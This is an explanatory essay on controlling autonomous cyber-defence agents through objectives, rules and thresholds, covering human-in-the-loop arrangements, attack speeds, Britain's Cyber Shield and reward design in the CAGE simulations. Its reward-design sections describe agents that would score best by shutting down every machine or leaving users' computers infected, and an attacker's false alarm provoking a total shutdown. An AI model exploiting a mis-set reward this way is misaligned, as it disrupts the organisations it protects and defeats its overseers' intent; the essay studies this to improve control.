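# Controlling autonomous cyber defence through objectives, rules and thresholds set in advance

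## What autonomous cyber defence systems do

Autonomous cyber defence is software that detects attacks on computer systems and chooses and carries out responses without a person deciding each one. It does part of the job of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and handles incidents. An analyst there reads an alert, works out whether it is real, and then may disconnect a machine or lock an account. Autonomous software goes through the same steps, and is used mainly because some attacks spread faster than an analyst can read the alerts. People still control what the software does, but mostly in advance, by setting its goals, the actions it may take and the level of confidence required before it takes them.

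A system counts as autonomous cyber defence only if it responds to threats itself. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) leaves intrusion detection out of its review of the field because a detector on its own makes no response. Most of the danger also comes from the response. If software disconnects a hospital's booking server because of a false alarm, the clinic stops, whereas an analyst checking the same alarm would lose only part of an afternoon.

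### One incident, step by step

Many designs share a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four read from and write to a common store of knowledge, which is the K in the loop's name, MAPE-K. *Set of ACR development guidelines* (Ali and Fransen, 2025), written for the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses this loop to describe systems that withstand attacks and recover from them without direct human control.

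Suppose someone in an accounts department opens an infected attachment late on a Friday. It installs ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand money for the key.

The monitoring step gathers readings. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) sorts the possible sources into five groups: network traffic, event logs, hardware measurements, readings from inside the operating system, and high-level inputs such as the organisation's current goals. On the accounts computer, disk activity jumps, an unfamiliar process opens hundreds of files a minute, and connections to the shared file server multiply.

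Analysis turns those readings into a judgement about what is happening. The software can look for signatures, which are known marks of earlier attacks, or for unusual behaviour. Signatures are by far the more common method because they need fewer resources to run, according to Kott and colleagues, but they produce false alarms and depend on someone having seen the attack before. The output here might be "probably ransomware, on this computer, under this employee's account". The software can't be certain because a backup job also accesses many files quickly.

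Next comes the plan, where the software weighs the responses open to it. Five are typical.

| Response | Effect on the accounts computer | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | None; an analyst gets a message | A few minutes of the analyst's time |
| Throttle | Network traffic or file changes slow down | One person works slowly |
| Isolate | All connections close except the security team's | One person stops work; for a server, so does everyone who relies on it |
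| Revoke credentials | The employee's password and open sessions stop working everywhere | The employee loses every service, and automated jobs using the account fail |
| Restore | A clean copy from backup replaces the contents | Work done since the last backup is gone |

Isolating a machine and suspending an account are both forms of containment, which stops an attack from spreading. The order of responses matters. If the attacker has stolen the employee's password, restoring the computer first achieves little, because the attacker can log straight back in. Vyas and colleagues distinguish the agents they study by their ability to choose a sequence of actions aimed at a later state, whereas simpler software works out only the best next action.

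In the execute step, the software sends its commands to the computer, the firewall or the directory that manages user accounts. Then the loop runs again. If files on the server are still changing after the accounts computer has gone offline, the attacker is probably using the account from somewhere else, and the software may revoke the account on the next pass.

The knowledge store holds the list of machines and their owners, the location of backups, past incidents and the results of the last action. It is easy to overlook, but errors in it can cause harm even when all four steps work as designed. For example, if the list shows the accounts computer as an ordinary desktop when it also runs the monthly payroll, the company may fail to pay its staff.

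### Playbooks, trained agents and language models

The loop does not specify how the software turns an analysis into a choice. Engineers build this step in three main ways, which differ in how much people decide in advance.

The oldest kind of system is the playbook, a written or coded sequence of steps for responding to a given kind of incident. An engineer might specify that when the ransomware detector reports more than 90% confidence, and the machine is not a server, the software should isolate the machine, suspend the account and open a ticket. People decide both the conditions and the actions in advance, so anyone who can read the code can predict the response. Playbooks have trouble with cases that the engineer did not foresee. Vyas and colleagues think modern attacks easily get past such fixed automation, though they are arguing for research into an alternative. Ali and Fransen argue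 that scripted rules are adequate where conditions are stable and predictable, and that autonomy there adds complexity at the expense of transparency. Most large networks have some parts that are stable and predictable and others that are not, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

A second kind of system uses reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in a practice environment and receives a numerical reward or penalty depending on the result. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing actions from what it observes, to collect more reward in the long run.

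People set the reward, the list of possible actions and the practice network for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent learns how to respond to ransomware during training, so nobody writes an instruction such as "isolate the accounts computer". The practice network may be a simulation, which is code that imitates machines and their states, or an emulation, which is made of virtual machines running real software. Both differ from the live network, and researchers call this difference the reality gap. Agents still need a practice network because they perform badly at first. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes unstable behaviour and poor early decisions before such agents settle on an effective strategy. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues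 from the US Army Cyber Institute, reports that trained agents are good at quick tactical choices, such as picking a containment action or changing a firewall rule. The same agents struggle on networks arranged differently from the ones they know.

The third kind of system uses a large language model to choose the response. The model has general knowledge from its training on text, so it can handle a network it hasn't practised on, and it can give its reasons in ordinary language. *COHORT* (2026), which is about hardening networks by replaying attacks on emulated copies, describes both as improvements on reinforcement learning, which produces agents that are opaque and hard to move from one environment to another. However, a model's stated reasons are only partial evidence of how it reached its choice. People set the model, its standing instructions, its tools and its permissions in advance.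 The instructions are often loose. For example, "Contain infections quickly and avoid disrupting the business" leaves the model to decide what to do about an infected payroll server. Permissions limit the model more firmly, since an agent with no access to the account directory should be unable to suspend anyone's account, whatever it concludes.

These designs overlap. *COHORT* has a further category of planning agents, which keep a model of the network's current state and assemble a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Designers also combine methods. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a team including researchers from Canada's defence research agency used a language model trained for security work to teach its decisions to a much smaller agent that needs little computing power. This should spare the small agent some of its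 early mistakes, but part of its behaviour then comes from another model, whose choices no person wrote down either.

Some people would not call a playbook autonomous. Ali and Fransen require an autonomous system to have awareness, make decisions, carry out actions and adapt, meaning that it learns from results and changes its behaviour. A fixed script does not adapt, but organisations still let scripts disconnect machines without human approval, so the problem of control applies to scripts too.

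### Where the person stands

Engineers and military planners describe human involvement with three phrases, which apply best to a single action.

With a human in the loop, the software monitors, analyses and plans, then waits for somebody to approve the action. If ransomware strikes on a Friday evening, it goes on encrypting files until the analyst on call approves a response. With a human on the loop, the software isolates the infected computer at once and tells the analyst, who can stop or reverse the action. With a human out of the loop, the software acts and nobody can intervene in time, although somebody may read the log later.

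One system can use all three arrangements. A company might let its software throttle traffic without supervision, isolate desktops while an analyst watches, and wait for approval before it touches a server. Whether an analyst is on or out of the loop depends heavily on time and attention. An analyst who has a stop button but receives four hundred notices an hour has too little time to review most of them, and so is out of the loop for those notices even if the design documents describe the role as on the loop.

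Ali and Fransen use a definition from a 2015 NATO report series, in which an autonomous system can understand a higher-level intent and choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. The definition explicitly allows for such oversight, so a system can be supervised and still be autonomous.

### How the field developed

The four-step loop came to security from autonomic computing, an approach IBM began promoting in 2001 and named after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious thought. Computer systems had grown too complicated for administrators to tune by hand, so IBM's idea from the start was that people would set goals in advance and the machines would configure, repair and protect themselves. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM drew the loop with its shared knowledge in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003).

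In 2016, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, publicly tested autonomous defence against live opponents at the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Teams entered machines that found flaws in software, patched their own copies and attacked flaws in rivals' systems, all without human help. Dotterrer and colleagues call the results technically impressive but narrow. The machines handled only the program formats and classes of flaw that the competition specified, and their methods did not carry over to the mixed software and varied networks of real organisations. The contest also mostly tested finding and repairing flaws, which is a different task from removing an intruder who is already inside a system.

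A NATO research group took up that second task in Prague in October 2017, when it met to discuss agents that would patrol friendly military networks and react to hostile software before it could do major damage or destroy the agents themselves. The motives included speed and the fact that vehicles and soldiers in the field often lose their connection, so an agent on board may have no person to consult. Kott and colleagues, reporting on the meeting, place agents on a scale from preprogrammed ones that answer specified events with preset actions to systems that plan and learn. The participants worried about control from the beginning, and their list of questions included how to ensure that an agent takes no undesirable destructive action. For systems connected to weapons, one proposal was to physically separate the part that can kill people and confine the agent to the rest.

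### What runs now

Security operations centres commonly use playbooks. Several commercial products go further and will isolate a machine or suspend an account without waiting for approval, if the customer turns that feature on. It is harder to establish how many customers do. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 security professionals, found that 87% were seeing more AI-driven threats and that few felt ready for them. Darktrace sells automatic response, so it has an interest in these findings. The survey measures concern about threats and does not count the machines that software disconnected by itself.

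Language models have made the most progress in finding software flaws and drafting fixes. OpenAI's Aardvark, for example, reads source code, tests suspected weaknesses in a sealed environment and writes patches, as Dotterrer and colleagues describe. Agents that fight an intruder across a whole network are less advanced. Most are trained by reinforcement learning in simulated networks, and Dotterrer and colleagues judge that current agents, for both attack and defence, fall short of what real operations demand.

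Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of deployment rather than the quality of the models. Dotterrer and colleagues observe that one person with little infrastructure can launch an automated attack, while an automated defence has to fit into existing systems, pass validation and get several departments to agree. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opens his September 2026 post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, with a similar idea from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

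### Britain's Cyber Shield

One of the most ambitious plans for autonomous defence also comes from the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In May 2026, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced that the agency had a blueprint for a national defence capability using AI agents. On 7 July the NCSC published an outline under the name Cyber Shield. "Red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them. They would be used first in government and critical sectors, and later through products that could spread commercially.

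SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* lists the six capabilities that the NCSC wants:

- reliable and explainable AI
- federated agents, which belong to separate organisations and communicate securely
- discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities
- coordinated detection and response
- national-level scanning
- national-level mitigation, such as automatic blocking of known malicious domains

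The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. In May, Keast-Butler spoke of operation within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*, but the July outline gave no timeline. The agency's 2026 annual review, in NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), still describes a programme "to build" agentic detection, analysis and response.

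Practitioners have mostly welcomed the aim but doubt that it will be achieved. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio said that old equipment and slow patching will keep many organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, whose team tests companies' security by breaking into their systems, commonly finds weak passwords and misconfigured systems. He doubts that an AI agent would flag many of the process failures that let attackers in.

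The NCSC proposes that agents work under the authority of their owners. A water company, for example, would run its own agents on its own network, and those agents would exchange warnings with agents at a bank or a ministry. But Computer Weekly describes agents working within parameters set by their owners, by government bodies or by regulators, and The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* quotes the NCSC as intending some to run national-level operations on behalf of the country. These arrangements could conflict. If a national agent blocks a domain that the water company's pumps need for software updates, both the company and the government have a claim to decide whether the block stays, and the published outline has no rule for choosing between them.

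## What it means to control a system in advance

When autonomous software disconnects the accounts department's computer from the network on a Friday night, nobody approves that particular act, but somebody set the objectives, rules and thresholds behind it, perhaps months earlier. Whether setting them in advance counts as control depends on how control is defined.

### Controllability

A defence system is controllable if the people in charge of it can decide what it may do, keep it within those limits, and change or stop it in time to make a difference. Each of these abilities is a matter of degree. Control engineers use a stricter definition, dating from Rudolf Kálmán's work around 1960, under which a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Operators don't need this stricter kind of control over a defensive agent, the component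 that chooses the response. A bank, for example, needs to keep its agent from taking certain actions, such as wiping a payments server, and to recover when the agent makes a mistake.

According to Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, the NCSC's guidance is that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. This is stricter than the definition above, which requires less understanding. A company can control a neural network fairly well without knowing why it isolates one desktop before another, provided that the neural network has access only to desktops.

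Predictability is separate from control. A script that disconnects every machine on which a detector fires is predictable, but the company doesn't control it if the engineer who wrote it has left and nobody knows how to switch it off. Nobody may be able to forecast whether an agent will alert an analyst or slow down one desktop, but the uncertainty does little harm if the agent's owner has accepted both outcomes.

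Reliability means doing the job consistently. An agent that stops nearly every ransomware attack is reliable, but its owner lacks control if it does so by shutting down servers it was instructed to leave alone. An agent that never exceeds its permissions but misses half of all attacks is controllable but not very useful.

Constant supervision can also fall short of control. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement, if any. The same applies to an analyst in a security operations centre who approves the sixtieth recommendation of a night shift after a two-second glance. The delegation added that people can put their judgement into effect through automation.

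### Control before and during operation

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, the trust people can place in the machine's performance. They studied the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials avoided the word "control" because it might suggest a tool that needs constant human input. Most of the directive's requirements apply before a weapon is used. Engineers must verify its hardware and software, and testers must try it in realistic conditions. The directive also requires a weapon to end an engagement or request human input if it can't complete the engagement as its operator intended. The directive exempts systems for cyberspace operations, so it serves here only as a comparison.

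While a defensive agent is running, people can override a decision, roll back an action or halt the agent, but these powers depend on earlier work. For example, an analyst can halt the agent only if an engineer has already built a stop switch and given the analyst an account that the agent can't suspend.

People who decide in advance how a system should respond have time to ask the finance department which servers it can't do without, but they don't know what the attack will look like. An analyst on call can look at the actual attack, but may have only four minutes to respond or may be asleep when it starts.

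In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system must act safely before people can provide the judgement and authorisation that existing regulations assume. They argue that people then exercise authority by designing the system instead of approving its actions. They use "agentic" only for software that selects among several permitted responses, which excludes playbooks.

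### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) how people could control a machine without operating it. They adapted John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when a person is responsible for an action, and arrived at two conditions for such control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

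Suppose a food distributor's agent isolates a server at 3 a.m. on a Sunday because an account that normally makes backups has started copying customer records to an unfamiliar address. The server also prints delivery labels, and forty lorries are due to leave at five. The company wants to protect its customers' data, but it also wants the lorries to leave on time.

Checking tracking means asking what the agent would have done if the facts had been different. If the company had scheduled a backup to a new site that night, would the agent have left the server alone? If the server had also carried the temperature alarms for the cold store, would the agent have blocked the one suspicious address and kept the rest of the server online? An agent that isolates any server once its detector passes 90% fails this test, even if the copying really was theft and isolation was the right response, because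 it doesn't respond to most of what the company cares about.

Tracing requires someone at the company, such as a security manager, who knew that the agent could isolate this server, knew roughly what that would do to the morning's deliveries, and accepted responsibility for allowing it. That person doesn't have to be awake at 3 a.m. There may be no such person. The supplier's engineers may never have heard of the lorries, and the manager may have turned on a default setting without reading what it covered. An analyst who clicked "approve" at 3.01 without understanding the alert wouldn't meet this requirement either. The section on accountability covers who should then answer for the spoiled food.

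Neither condition determines whose reasons the company should put first when the security manager wants the server offline and the depot manager wants it running. A system could also meet both conditions at 3 a.m. and have no working stop switch five minutes later, which is why the definition of controllability above includes the power to change or stop the system.

### The argument for control in advance

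The case for relying on such control has six premises:

1. Some responses must come before a person can decide.
2. Objectives can state what the organisation wants.
3. Rules can cover the situations that matter.
4. Thresholds can sort cases well enough on uncertain evidence.
5. People can notice failures, stop the system and revise its limits.
6. The deployed system stays within its limits, even under attack.

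Therefore, people control the system without deciding each case.

The first premise gives a reason to delegate decisions, but it doesn't show that anyone controls them once they are delegated. That depends on the other five premises, which concern objectives, rules, thresholds, human intervention and testing. Later sections assess whether those five hold.

The argument is weakest for attacks that are both fast and unfamiliar. Rules will never cover everything, and the natural remedy is a threshold that sends unfamiliar cases to a person. But if the attack is fast, the person will be too late.

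Dotterrer and colleagues, at West Point, think there is a growing gap between what AI agents can do in cyber operations and the mechanisms people have for using them responsibly. They call this gap the "control deficit" and divide it into four parts: technical weaknesses, which keep agents from working outside controlled settings and give attackers new ways in; operators' distrust of systems whose reasoning they can't see; inadequate governance; and the risk that tools with both defensive and offensive uses will escalate a conflict.

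They argue that these parts reinforce one another. For example, commanders who distrust an agent may keep it off live networks, so nobody gains the experience needed to write good rules for it, and the commanders have no reason to trust it more. The researchers developed this thesis through three months of weekly discussions, and also drew on published work and anonymous experts. They describe the analysis as interpretive, and it doesn't measure how wide the gap is or how fast it grows. It is still a useful warning against arguing directly from premise 1 to deployment, because faster attacks increase the pressure to use agents without making the agents easier to govern.

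### How fast attacks move

Premise 1 holds for a response when a person would be too late and software would not. Let *H* be the time from the first detectable step of an attack to damage that is hard to undo. Let *D* be the time needed to detect the attack, *P* the time a person takes to read the alert, understand it and approve a response, and *E* the time the response takes to work. Software needs to act by itself when

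*D* + *E* < *H* < *D* + *P* + *E*.

If *H* is longer than the sum on the right, there is time to ask a person. If *H* is shorter than the sum on the left, the software will also act too late, and the organisation would do better to spend its money on prevention and backups.

Published figures measure *H* only roughly. The best known is breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) cites an average of 1 hour 58 minutes from CrowdStrike's 2018 report.

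CrowdStrike used to aim to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and remedy it in sixty. A team that met the first two targets would understand an average intrusion after about eleven minutes, with eighteen left to contain it. In the 27-second case, the intruder would reach a second machine before the team had detected anything. Software that relied on one-minute detection would also be too late, so this case is a poor argument for autonomous response unless detection gets faster too.

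The number of decisions matters as much as the time available for each. Columbus describes a 2026 campaign against at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations, in which an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse) from the server that manages the network's logins. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike estimates that such agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, while a person at a keyboard issues dozens. A defender who needs five minutes to approve one block may find that the attacker has already moved on, and the next block needs approval too. This need for repeated approvals is a better argument for delegating a series of actions than any single record time.

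Some criminals specialise in breaking into systems and pass their access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on investigations by its incident response company, Mandiant, reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, which leaves almost no delay. The attackers may not have stolen or encrypted anything by then, and the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Even so, an analyst can no longer safely leave an apparently minor infection for a few hours.

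These companies sell security services, and they see the incidents their customers bring them. They don't attribute all the speed to AI. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the 27-second breakout was "human speed with better tools". People still drive most of the attacks tracked in Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks*. But by autumn, CrowdStrike's threat hunters had recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first. Premise 1 doesn't depend on how quickly that trend continues, because people with good tools could already outpace an analyst in some cases.

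### Slow attacks

Other attacks leave plenty of time to respond. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) drew on interviews with 23 experts for *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Alan Turing Institute. They accept that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step, but point out that large files take time to transfer and that even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection. Some tasks can therefore wait for human approval.

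Newer figures weaken the point about transfers but don't overturn it. Columbus reports that Palo Alto Networks' incident response unit found its fastest cases took 72 minutes from first access to data theft, four times faster than a year earlier. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes an intrusion in which data began to leave within four minutes. The time available to respond depends on what the attacker wants, because copying a hospital's entire archive of scans still takes a while once it starts, whereas a list of administrators' passwords could be gone in a second.

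Stealth remains common. Mandiant reports that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, mainly because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT worker operations. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* gives 122 days for espionage cases. Longer periods give defenders more chances to detect an intruder, but they don't guarantee time to think afterwards. A ransomware group may explore a network quietly for a week and then encrypt everything in one night, so the time defenders have to discuss a response depends on when they detect the intrusion.

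### Slow organisations

Dave Chismon's September 2026 essay for the NCSC raises a different concern, which is that much of the delay in defence has little to do with how fast anyone can read an alert. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats the essay's examples, which include getting a budget to replace an old server, finding a time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. A faster agent does not shorten any of these delays.

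Chismon also argues that automation suits attackers better, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's software gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works or the malware reports back. A defender who blocks an address and then sees no attacks for a week can't easily tell whether the block worked or nobody was attacking. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the remote-access service it was meant to protect. Some board members, he adds, would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that does the same damage. Because mistakes can do so much harm and success is so hard to measure, Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

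Requiring a person to weigh every action at the time rules out control in advance, but Chismon's practical advice is less absolute. His essay includes a framework for judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, all of which an organisation can assess for a type of action before an attack begins. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and regards making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy as an unsolved problem. His view seems to be that premises 2 to 6 don't yet hold for most actions that matter.

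A recent incident gives some support to both sides. On 21 September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to take over the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit. AI agents ran the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that the institute needed 19 minutes to detect it, 19 hours to mount a first response and nine more hours to contain it. During those 19 hours, the team was working out a containment plan, and its volunteers had to assemble in person. Permission agreed beforehand to cut off the ticketing server might have saved most of a day. But somebody would have had to get that permission when there was no emergency and colleagues had other priorities, which is the kind of organisational problem Chismon has in mind. A company with a paid night shift should respond faster than volunteers can, though it may have more departments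 to persuade.

### Which responses need machine speed

Lohn and colleagues sensibly argue that what matters is whether defenders can act before attackers achieve their goals. Their example of a very fast attack is the wiper malware that Russia launched against Ukraine just before the 2022 invasion. It disabled computers by deleting software they needed to start up. Engineers analysed and named it within hours, but that was too late for the computers it had already wiped.

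In the table below, only the breakout times are measured figures, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Response | Time before serious harm | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a desktop where malware is encrypting or wiping files | Seconds to minutes | Software |
| Stop an intruder reaching a second machine | 27 seconds at the fastest, 29 minutes on average | Software, or sometimes a quick analyst |
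| End a session on a stolen account | Minutes | Software for ordinary accounts, a person for accounts that run services |
| Stop a bulk transfer of data | Minutes to hours | Software can slow the transfer while a person decides |
| Remove a spy who has been inside for months | Usually days | A person, because a partial response may warn the spy |
| Patch a server or rebuild it from backup | Hours to weeks | A person |

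Electricity grids may need even faster responses. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of isolating a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent failures from spreading. But they note that grid operators currently tend to limit defensive software to network measures and forbid it to switch physical equipment without human authorisation. A fixed rule that engineers have tested thoroughly may be better for responses that must happen in milliseconds. Speed is a reason to automate a response, but an organisation needs a further reason to let software choose among responses, such as an attacker who changes tactics every 30 seconds.

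Some fast decisions can also be provisional. An agent might isolate a desktop for fifteen minutes and page the analyst, who then has that long to make a decision that was originally due in seconds. This works less well for servers that the business can't spare for fifteen minutes, which are often the ones attackers most want.

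## Objectives: telling the system what to protect

Premise 2 of the argument for control in advance was that an organisation can express what it wants as objectives. For an agent that learns by trial and error, the objective is a reward function, a formula that scores the agent after each step of practice. The formula can define the trade-off between security and service exactly. But somebody has to make up its numbers, and a small mistake in them can give a disastrous response the best score.

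### From a mission to a score

The CAGE challenges are public contests for defensive agents in simulated networks. TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, runs them. In the second contest, from 2022, the network supports a factory. The network has 13 machines, including ordinary computers, a few enterprise servers and an operational server that the factory can't work without. The attacker starts with control of one user's computer and tries to reach the operational server.

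In words, the agent's mission is to limit the attacker's presence while keeping the network working. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the formula that the organisers used for this mission. At every step,

reward = −0.1 × (*h* − 1) − *s* − *r* − 10*d*

where *h* is the number of ordinary computers under the attacker's full control and *s* is the number of servers. The value of *r* is 1 if the agent restores a machine at that step, and *d* is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Otherwise both are 0. The "− 1" leaves out the attacker's first computer, because the agent has no way to evict the attacker from it. A perfect total is zero. Against an attacker that headed straight for the operational server, several of the best entries lost 11 to 14 points over 100 steps, slightly more than the price of one disruption.

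The penalty for restoring a machine represents the disruption to people using it, as *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) explains, but it also affects which machines are worth restoring. An agent that restores a server loses one point and saves one point for every step the attacker would have stayed, so it makes up the penalty after one step. For an ordinary computer, this takes ten steps. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that this difference biases agents towards leaving users' computers infected, even though the attacker has to go through them to reach the operational server.

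In the fourth contest, from 2024, agents protect a base that coordinates drone patrols. Most of the penalties depend on whether users can do their work, and they change when a mission begins. The table gives some of the penalties from TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*.

| Zone | User can't work on own computer | User can't reach a service | Attacker gains access or disrupts a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, at all times | 1 | 1 | 3 |
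| Restricted zone A, before any mission | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Restricted zone A, during mission A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Operational zone A, before any mission | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operational zone A, during mission A | 10 | 0 | 10 |

During mission A, the team loses ten points if a user in the operational zone can't work because the agent is restoring the computer, the same penalty as for a disruption by the attacker. The agent therefore gains little by taking down a busy machine to protect it.

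These tables leave out a penalty that is in the code. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator also deducts a point for every Restore command, even one it discards because the agent is still busy with an earlier action. KEEP, one of the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison, sends about 77 Restore commands per run. The penalty makes up 41.4% of KEEP's total loss and 40 of the 51 points between it and its rival, H-MARL. Most of the gap therefore comes from how often each defender sends Restore commands, and somebody comparing the two scores might overestimate how much better H-MARL is at stopping attackers.

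The second contest had a different coding problem. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that the reward was supposed to depend on how many machines the attacker had exploited, but only certain types of exploit reliably triggered it. These discrepancies took time to find even though specialists built both contests and published the code, and fewer people will probably read a company's private reward function.

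### When switching everything off scores best

Suppose a company has 100 machines and expects an attack to compromise five of them, but can't tell which five. The agent's reward function deducts 10 points for each compromised machine and *c* points for each machine taken offline. If the agent leaves everything running, the expected loss is 5 × 10 = 50 points. If it takes every machine offline, the loss is 100*c*. Switching everything off therefore scores better whenever *c* is below 0.5.

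If the penalty is 0.4 points per offline machine, shutting down all 100 loses 40 points, which is less than the expected loss from staying online. Yet 0.4 might not look odd to designers, because it makes a compromise 25 times as bad as an outage. The agent would shut down every machine rather than just some, because each has the same 5% chance of compromise, and taking any one offline loses 0.4 points but prevents an average loss of 0.5.

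Better detection helps because it lets the agent treat machines according to their risk. If *p* is the probability that a machine is or will be compromised, the agent gains by taking it offline when *c* is less than 10*p*. With *c* set at 2 points, it would disconnect only the machines with more than a 20% chance of compromise. However, the same setting becomes dangerous if something raises the agent's estimate for the whole network. Suppose an alarm, perhaps a false one that the attacker set off on purpose, convinces the agent that 25 machines are at risk, but it can't tell which. The agent then gives every machine a 25% chance of compromise, so it disconnects them all and shuts the company down.

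A total shutdown is sometimes the right response. A company facing malware that wipes every disk it reaches might well prefer a day offline to losing everything. But whoever set the penalty for downtime may not have realised that they were also deciding whether the system would shut everything down in such a case.

As an extreme case, Lohn and colleagues warned that an agent whose only goal is to "keep malware off of all systems" may achieve it by turning the systems off. That goal includes no penalty for downtime, so any chance of infection is enough to justify a shutdown.

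Setting a fixed penalty for the loss of each machine causes another problem. If two servers back each other up, losing one may do almost no harm, but losing both might stop all sales. Adding up the separate penalties doesn't account for this, however carefully the company sets each one.

### Weighting several goals

The obvious remedy is to increase the penalty for downtime and add penalties for other harms, such as stolen data and disruptive firewall changes. Lohn and colleagues point out that the agent also has to balance present against future security. For example, leaving an intruder connected for an hour may show how they got in.

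A weighted sum of this kind at least makes the designers write down their priorities, but the exact numbers can be hard to defend. Yawning Titan, another widely used simulator, deducts 10 points for isolating a machine, 8 for adding a decoy machine and 1 for restoring a machine, and awards half a point for doing nothing. Isolating one machine is therefore penalised as heavily as restoring ten. Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and found no clear justification for them. Most security engineers could probably rank the four actions by how disruptive they are, but it is much harder to say that one is exactly ten times as disruptive as another.

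In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tried using a language model to design rewards, because the task is hard even for experts. They gave the model descriptions of the simulated network and several styles of attacker and defender, then trained agents on the rewards it proposed. Their results suggest that these rewards can produce effective defences. This could save experts a lot of work, but someone at each company would still need to supply details such as how much an hour without the payroll server costs.

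In a weighted sum, enough of one good thing makes up for any amount of a bad one, whatever the weights. If a hospital's agent earns points for each infection it prevents on office computers, preventing enough of them will outweigh an outage on the wards.

### Maximising security within a downtime limit

The other remedy is to take downtime out of the sum and put a limit on it. The agent then solves a constrained problem:

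maximise E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ] subject to E[*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ] ≤ *B*

Here *r*₁ is the security reward at the first step, *d*₁ is the downtime the agent causes at that step, and so on for *n* steps. *B* is the downtime budget, and E means the average over many runs. With a budget of 20 machine-hours a day, the agent can't regularly switch off 100 machines, however much security reward that would earn.

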